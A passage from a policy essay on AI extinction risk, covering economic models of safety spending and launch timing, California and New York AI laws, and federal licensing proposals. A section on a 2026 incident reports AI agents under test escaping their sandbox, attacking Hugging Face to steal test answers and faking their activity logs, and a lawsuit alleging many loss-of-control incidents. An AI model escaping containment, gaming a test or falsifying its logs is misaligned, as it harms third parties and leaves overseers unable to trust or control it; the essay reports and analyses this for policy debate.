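and to 340 million Americans it is worth $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. A cut from 2% to 1% would be worth the same. Even a cut from 10% to 9.9% would be worth $3.4 trillion.

These calculations become unreliable as the risks grow. People reveal the value they put on their lives through small risks, such as those of a dangerous job, where the money at stake is a small part of their income. Applied to the whole 10% risk, the same value implies that an average American would pay $1 million to remove it, nearly twelve years of the country's output per person. Most people don't have $1 million, and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. Adding up individual deaths also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of humanity, though many people would find the chance of extinction much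 worse. The $34 trillion figure is therefore good evidence that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth an enormous amount, but it isn't a reliable estimate of that amount.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) built a model that accounts for some of this strain. He starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

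In the model, people choose what share of GDP to spend on safety, and a one-time extinction risk then either materializes or doesn't. If *s* is the share they spend, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Even these justify spending 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180).

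In his main case, a 1% risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A simple value-of-life calculation gives much too high a figure for spending, about 40% of GDP every year. The exact version gives 15.8%, because it accounts for the greater harm of giving up each further dollar as people grow poorer.

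Jones also tries a fixed 2% risk, for which the best share of GDP to spend is 23.2%. Putting 10% into the otherwise unchanged equation gives about 40% of GDP a year for ten years. Raising the risk tenfold, from 1% to 10%, therefore multiplies the spending by only two and a half. That spending would reduce the risk from 10% to about 5.3%, which is still more than 500,000 times Russell's limit. A country could make a huge, worthwhile effort and still fail the tolerable-risk test almost as badly as if it had done nothing.

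The best share of GDP to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and Jones assumes these effectiveness figures without measuring them. To allow for the uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs and a risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was still zero in about one run in eight.

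None of these results counts people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue, in Jones's summary, that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large amounts against existential risk even if it ignores future generations. A finance ministry that applied its usual rules consistently would already pay for a lot of prevention. When Jones also counts one future generation the size of today's population, the best share in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

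### Whether to build it at all

The spending model assumes that someone will build the AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks whether the AI is worth having. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the 1%, but it is very close to the 1.05% annual risk implied by a 10% risk over ten years.

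The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same benefit, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra wealth falls faster, as economists commonly assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk were 2% a year, they shouldn't start under either assumption.

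In a second version, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how fast extra wealth loses its value, and the columns with fewer deaths assume that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Value of extra wealth | 10% growth | 10% growth, fewer deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, fewer deaths |
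| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Falls very fast (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because, with γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth. In the other rows, a 10% risk is too high if AI only makes people richer, however rich, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. Extra money means little to someone who has plenty, while extra years of life directly offset the risk of being killed by AI. So two people can agree on the 10% risk and the value of money but disagree about building AI because they expect it to reduce death rates by different amounts.

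In the model, the only options are to adopt AI now or never adopt it. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better if the risk would fall in the meantime. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and pausing first is best in some of his corrected results from August 2025.

### Delay also costs lives

Russell has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI extinction a serious subject, rejects the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that someone who declines to play roulette is safe, but humanity has no safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe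 heart disease who must either have a dangerous operation or certainly die of the disease later.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

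(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would still be 33%. A 10% risk is well within both.

Few people who want to slow AI down insist on never building it, so the harder question is how long to wait. A rough answer comes from comparing the deaths a delay would allow with the deaths it would prevent. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would allow 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of the people now alive. To prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive, the delay must cut the extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.3%. If superintelligence would have saved only half of the 60 million, perhaps because new treatments take years to reach everyone, a cut of about 0.35 points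 is enough.

The same arithmetic limits how long a delay can be justified. Waiting can remove at most the 10% risk, and deaths during the wait, at about 0.7 percentage points a year, outweigh that after about 14 years. Anyone who counts only people now alive must therefore reject a longer ban on superintelligence, unless its benefits would be much smaller than Bostrom supposes or the risk is much higher than 10%.

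Bostrom's own timing model leads to shorter waits. It gives the best delay in years as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of results for starting risks of 1%, 5%, 20% and higher. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. The formula also covers a 10% risk. If that risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch immediately, and if it halves each year, they should wait about 19 months. Waiting pays at all only if research cuts the risk by about a fifth a year.

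Much of this impatience comes from Bostrom's assumption that an average of 40 remaining years means a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive are young enough to be unlikely to die in the next few years, so a short delay does much less harm than his model implies. With the real death rate in his formula, waiting is worthwhile once research cuts a 10% risk by about 6% a year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is nearly five years, compared with none at Bostrom's death rate.

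Bostrom adds three refinements. The best launch date usually moves later if people care less about years far in the future, and it moves earlier if life after superintelligence is much better. People also tend to avoid large gambles with their lives. He notes that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and allowing for this caution lengthens the waits somewhat. With all three refinements, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about 13 months, and a 5% risk justifies none.

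He thinks the timing of the pause matters more. Once AGI exists, safety researchers can test the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects rapid progress in the first months, then slower gains. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is available and then pause for months or a few years before putting it to wide use. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. The crude tests he imagines usually couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

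Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might refuse to support a later one that mattered more. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer hardware would keep improving, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become oppressive, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms is.

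### Replies to Bostrom

Bengio had already answered the general argument. He writes that if faster progress doubles life expectancy but risks everyone's death or the loss of democracy, the bet isn't worth much, and it may be better to find the cure for cancer a little later. By the break-even calculation, he would have to show that a year of waiting would cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points for the delay to benefit people now alive. He could show this with a lower starting risk than Bostrom's model requires, but not from the size of the risk alone.

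In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position he thinks Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His earlier point about consent is a serious problem for the surgery analogy. A heart patient decides for himself, but an AI company would be operating on everyone, including people who feel perfectly well. Their interests also differ, as Bostrom recognizes. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the coming year, so a cut in extinction risk of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough to make a year's delay worthwhile for her. Nobody has asked either group what it wants, and an average over all people alive hides the difference between them.

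Bostrom's claims are also narrower than "launch soon". He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that it omits important considerations, including the view that reducing existential risk matters most. He also appears to have written a reply under the paper saying that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct approach.

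### When future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth. If their lives count as much as present ones, cutting extinction risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point would offset the 60 million deaths caused by a year's delay, so almost any delay that made AI even slightly safer would be worth it.

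But delay is risky for future people too, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI. Humanity should wait as long as another year raises its chance of surviving the launch by proportionally more than the chance that another disaster destroys it that year. If the other dangers total 0.1% a year and the AI risk is 10%, a year's delay must cut the AI risk by 0.09 percentage points, about an eighth of the cut needed to justify the delay for present people. Binder was surprised at how easily launching with a final risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But if the other dangers are as rare as the asteroids in Russell's comparison, humanity can wait for a very long time.

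When Jones gives the future more weight in his model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. It rises because every later generation would enjoy longer lives and more people would be alive at any time. The second result depends on a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If people could wait 20 years for a safer system, nearly all those future generations would still get the longer lives, and the case for accepting such a high risk would mostly disappear.

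Häggström thinks that arguments about the distant future are an impractical detour when AI may kill people who are alive today. He is right that the case for acting doesn't need them, since Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, justifies spending large sums without counting anyone unborn. But they do affect how long a pause could be justified. At a 10% risk, someone who counts only the living can't justify waiting much beyond 14 years, though they might accept a century if they also counted future generations.

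### Which steps of strictness follow

Russell's limit implies a licensing system. He told the US Senate in a statement that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe, and in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* he said that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. A limit of one in 100 million would in effect prohibit superintelligence, because no company could get a licence until someone found a way to prove such a system safe. This explains how Russell could sign the October 2025 letter against building superintelligence and then tell Handelsblatt that it wasn't meant as a demand for a ban.

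The looser limits support at least a conditional pause. If the risk is 10%, Aaronson's 2% limit means halting until the risk has fallen by four-fifths. Häggström wants companies to stop and calls for "fierce regulation", first in the United States and soon afterwards in binding international agreements. Bengio writes that in a perfectly coordinated world, people could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI. That would amount to a ban on such experiments for as long as the risk remained.

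Cost-benefit analysis supports a transparency rule, then mandatory testing, then licensing, as long as each added measure removes enough risk to justify its cost. Removing a single percentage point of risk is worth trillions of dollars, so even an expensive licensing system could qualify. Jones's results support a prohibition if AI would bring only wealth and the 10% risk couldn't be reduced, but not if AI would also halve the death rate.

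Bostrom's reasoning fits a short conditional pause after AGI exists, and it counts heavily against an early or open-ended prohibition. He is relatively favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions. He also thinks a rule allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, though officials would struggle to write the standards. But if future generations count fully, the pause should last until the benefit of another year of safety work is smaller than the harm expected from other dangers in that year, which could mean decades of prohibition.

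A transparency rule alone would be enough for a 10% risk only if the downsides of every stricter rule outweighed the extra safety. Even Bostrom's plan requires more than transparency, since he stresses that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay a launch when the results are bad.

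## Why do scientists who fear extinction support light rules?

None of the three California bills that Hinton, Bengio and Russell have backed would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. The table compares them with New York's RAISE Act, which began as a stricter bill and ended up close to California's law. Operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and only very large models reach 10²⁶.

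| Bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Who could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Test, install safeguards, keep a means of shutdown, hire yearly auditors, report incidents within 72 hours, release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | The company, or a court at the Attorney General's request |
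| SB 813, California, proposed in 2025 | Developers who choose to join | Meet safety standards written by private bodies | None for staying out | The company |
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | The company |
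| RAISE Act, New York, in force from January 2027 | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53, plus disclosure of ownership | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million for later ones | The company |

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) came closest to giving someone outside the company the power to stop a model. Its final text required a developer to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training began. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

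The company would have made that judgement itself. But the Attorney General could have sued over any violation and asked a court to order the company to stop, even if nobody had been hurt. Fines would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing could have brought a $100 million fine, a hundred times the most that SB 53 allows.

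The ban on unreasonable risk didn't apply to a model that a company was only training or testing, a gap that matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI escaping human control. The company still had to secure such a model and take reasonable care, but it could keep building something very dangerous in its own laboratory.

### The letter of August 2024

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig knew how little the bill demanded. They wrote in a letter to California's leaders that it contained no licensing, required no government permission for training or release, and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They added that it didn't impose strict liability, under which a company would pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. They called it "a remarkably light-touch piece of legislation" relative to the scale of the risks. Critics who say that the rules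 these scientists support are too weak for the dangers they describe are making a point the scientists made themselves.

The admission that the bill had no licensing regime was also a pitch to a governor worried about driving companies out of the state. According to the letter, the bill was also less restrictive than European and Chinese rules, and large developers had already promised to do much of what it required. TIME quoted a RAND researcher as saying in June 2024 that the bill would cover no existing system.

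The four professors were frank about the weakness of the remedy but much less so about the size of the danger, and they left their own estimates out of the letter. They warned of attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and autonomous AI agents, which act without step-by-step human direction. They called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing. They never mentioned extinction, and a legislator who read the letter would not have learned that one of them had publicly put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten.

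They called the bill both the "bare minimum" and a "first step". Only the first phrase implies that anything weaker won't do, since a first step can be of any size. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, repeated both phrases when he answered Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who, like LeCun, opposed the bill. He argued that companies can't be left to "grade their own homework", although he had just praised the bill for relying on self-assessment. The yearly audits only partly resolve this, since the auditor would have checked whether a company had complied with the law, but the company would still have decided whether its model was safe enough to release.

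Bengio also hoped for further amendments to meet some of the industry's concerns. When the professors wrote their letter, the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. The final text required only "reasonable care", which is easier to show after something has gone wrong. So the supposed minimum became weaker within weeks, and its supporters kept supporting it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, quotes Hinton as saying it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth".

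### Below the bare minimum

Eight months later, in April 2025, the same four men and 17 others signed another letter, which the nonprofit Fathom (2025) published, in favour of SB 813. They supported a system of private standards bodies that the Attorney General would accredit. Companies could choose whether to follow these bodies' standards, and those that did would receive "certain legal protections".

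The endorsement of SB 813 is the hardest to reconcile with a 10% risk of extinction. A reckless company could stay out of the bill's voluntary scheme. A careful one that joined might face a weaker threat of lawsuits, so the bill would reduce the danger only if the private standards prevented more harm than the stronger threat would have. The signatories argued that expert bodies can keep up with AI better than government agencies can. That may be true, but up-to-date standards do little about a company that ignores them. Many of the signatories agreed that more had to be done, though they may not have agreed on what. Yet they also called SB 813 "the most responsive, well-designed model yet", which is strange because they had recently described a much stronger bill as the least that would work.

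The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) at least binds the companies it covers. A large developer must publish and follow a plan that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. The law doesn't set the level of safety the plan has to reach. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so the same requirements apply to the risk of a large industrial accident and the risk of human extinction.

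Hinton endorsed SB 53 in July 2025, when it was a stronger bill. That month's version would have required outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. By September, legislators had dropped the audit requirement. They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

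Russell supported the weakened bill anyway. In a press release from Senator Wiener's office, he said that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future and repeated the 2024 letter's comparison with sandwich shops. He praised the legislature's "thoughtful" approach and urged Newsom to sign. He didn't call the law sufficient or a first step. Hinton had called its transparency requirements an important step. Several others quoted in the press release defended SB 53 because it would provide information. One of them, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, said it would "make sure we have information about risks from this technology."

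The scientists have a fair defence for supporting SB 53. They had called SB 1047 the minimum for effective regulation, but they could support SB 53 as a way to learn about the danger without thinking it regulates that danger effectively. This defence is weaker for SB 813, which they praised as a model of governance.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

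The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed the ban on risky releases. New York went further than California in some areas, including incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so officials may be able to tighten some requirements without another bill.

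### How disclosure could lower the risk

For a disclosure law to prevent an extinction, a danger sign has to appear early enough, someone has to report it, someone with power has to act on the report, and the action has to work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chances of these four things are 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, each assuming that the ones before it have happened. The law then prevents

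80% × 50% × 25% × 50% = 5%

of the extinctions that would otherwise occur, and a 10% risk falls to 9.5%. Perfect reporting would double the effect and bring the risk down to 9%. But if a regulator could stop a model, and this raised the 25% to 75%, the effect would triple even with imperfect reporting, and the risk would fall to 8.5%. Reports are worth more when somebody has the power to act on them, and that power is worth little if nobody hears about the danger.

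The calculation leaves out one benefit. A company that must show its safety plan to rivals, customers and its own staff may write a better one, and may be more careful even if no one reports anything.

Whistleblowers matter more under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not require auditors. California will have to rely on employees to find out whether companies comply, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Yet the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered an escaped model could fall back on California's general whistleblower law if the company had broken a rule, but she might have no protection if the model was dangerous and the company had broken no rule. SB 1047 would have protected her in both cases, along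 with contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrower wording to late amendments.

### The hack that nobody had to report

Incident reporting failed in its first major case, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many AI agents when they broke out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They were trying to steal the answers to their test. Some also faked parts of their activity logs.

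A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Dangerous deception by a model is the only category of incident that requires no injury or damage, but it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Since this was a test of hacking rather than deception, a lawyer could argue that the faked logs should have counted, but the state evidently read the law more narrowly.

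The definition in SB 1047 was broader. Companies would have had to report within 72 hours if a model did something no user had asked for, or if their controls critically failed, and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right that the hack would have had to be reported. But the bill's ban on unreasonable risk wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from running the test, because of the exception for testing.

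The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. The company also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular as early as May. They also agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents, which didn't trigger the law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In those months the public learned far more from voluntary disclosure than from the disclosure law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

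### Enforcing a company's own promises

The duty to follow a published plan comes closest to a real constraint in SB 53, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But it also gives a company a reason to promise little, and a company can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also modest, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

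California relied on much older kinds of law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, which is more than SB 53 offers. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

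The suit suggests that published plans could eventually help by giving states grounds to sue. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, which he could hardly do if the company had made none. SB 53 forces companies to make more such promises, and in detail. But the state sued four months after the attack, and no court has ruled yet. If the escaped agents had been able to kill large numbers of people, a lawsuit in November would have been useless.

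### Do weak laws delay stronger ones?

The remaining argument for disclosure is that it gives legislators the evidence they need for better laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on this ground and call it "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They aren't neutral judges of the law, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped it, and he now works at Anthropic.

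Little of that evidence has arrived so far. The state's first yearly summary of incidents, due in January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated, and the public has no right to see the individual reports. If incidents like the Hugging Face attack don't qualify, the summary could be nearly empty, and a hurried legislator might take that as good news.

Critics can argue that modest laws do more harm than slowing progress, because they can displace stronger ones. When Mission Local asked about Newsom's veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson replied that he had since signed SB 53, offering the weaker law as an answer to people who wanted the stronger one. In New York, the legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, when Governor Hochul had it rewritten to match SB 53. By supporting SB 53, the scientists helped create the template that replaced the tougher bill. But Hochul might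 have vetoed the RAISE Act if she had had no milder model to copy, leaving New York with no such law. In California, SB 53 did not displace SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

There is some evidence that weak laws prepare the way for stronger ones, but not much. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but that extends the rules to another state without making them stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Constantin describes this as the first such request from a major AI company. Because the law already existed, OpenAI could propose a specific amendment, and legislators could question state officials in public about why the law hadn't applied. But the pressure came from a hack that OpenAI had revealed voluntarily, and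 the company wanted the new duty to cover only conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed inadequate reporting of serious incidents among the problems California needed to fix.

Federal law could also undo all of this. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted state laws with a weak federal one, the states couldn't build on what they have. The scientists' next demands therefore matter. Hinton, at least, has asked for more than SB 53, and by October 2026 he was calling for approval before release.

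## Would licensing lower the risk enough?

By October 2026, when Hinton called for approval before release, some of his colleagues had been asking for something similar for over three years. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell wanted a regulator with the power to take an AI system off the market if it copied itself or broke into other computers. Bengio asked for limits on who may have access to powerful systems, and for new agencies to enforce safety rules. Amodei, the third witness, said that a new model should have to pass a set of safety tests before its developer could release it.

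Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues made the most explicit demand in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future AI systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. This goes further than requiring approval before release, because it covers a model while the company is still building it. But they asked governments to be ready to license, not to start licensing. Three months later, Bengio, Hinton and Russell assured California's leaders that SB 1047 contained no licensing.

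OpenAI also advocated licensing for frontier models before the federal government turned against AI regulation, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *Toward a Federal Framework*. By mid-2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all asking for outside control of their best models, though licensing was only part of what they proposed.

### What the company chiefs proposed

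Licensing keeps a model off the market until an authority approves it, whereas a power to block lets a company release the model unless the authority objects. The difference matters most when the authority is slow, short of staff or unsure, because the company can then release the model under a power to block but not under licensing.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal authority to stop or deter dangerous deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the plan, Anthropic admits that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and have at least one independent evaluator review them. The government could then block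 a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, or fine the company in proportion to its worldwide revenue.

Press accounts made the plan sound firmer than it is. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes a federal agency that could block a release from "Day 1". But Anthropic's summary says policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach" and adapt it as models improve and evaluators gain experience. The summary also doesn't say that a company must wait for permission.

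Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that companies first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would make this second stage a true licence. In July 2026 he hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but he set no date for the compulsory stage. Under his plan, the review would stay voluntary if nobody could build a reliable test, even though a regulator who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones has more reason to hold them back.

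Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios adds that the forum would certify both. Access to frontier models is a strong incentive for countries that lack them but a weak one for companies that build their own, so the main pressure on OpenAI would be the threat of losing markets. Within the US, OpenAI had asked for less than Anthropic. The evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal couldn't block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

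### Three bills in Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had two serious frontier AI bills and one discussion draft to consider. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Only the MONITOR Act contains a full licence. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would evaluate the models. Schiff wrote in September that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), so for him, at least, licensing is partly a response to the risk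 of extinction.

Hashim and colleagues nevertheless judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

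The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If a 10% extinction risk is spread evenly over ten years, 1.5 percentage points of it fall within those 18 months, more than the 1% that Bengio calls unacceptable.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text would have required government licences for private verifiers but not for AI models. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have had to retain a licensed verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce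 Secretary, who could have suspended the model. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | Who can stop it | Reach inside the company | Is it a licence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, June 2026 | The company, then an independent evaluator | The government | Unclear; the power is over "deployment" | No, a power to block |
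| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded standards body | The same body, once its tests become compulsory | None before release | Only in the compulsory stage |
| Altman, July 2026 | An international forum | The forum, by withholding certification and access | Not stated | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A private verifier | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Training and internal use | No, a power to block |
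| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | A private verifier | The new regulator | Approval concerns release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Tests before internal use | Nearly; it combines binding standards with a power to block |

### How a licence would work

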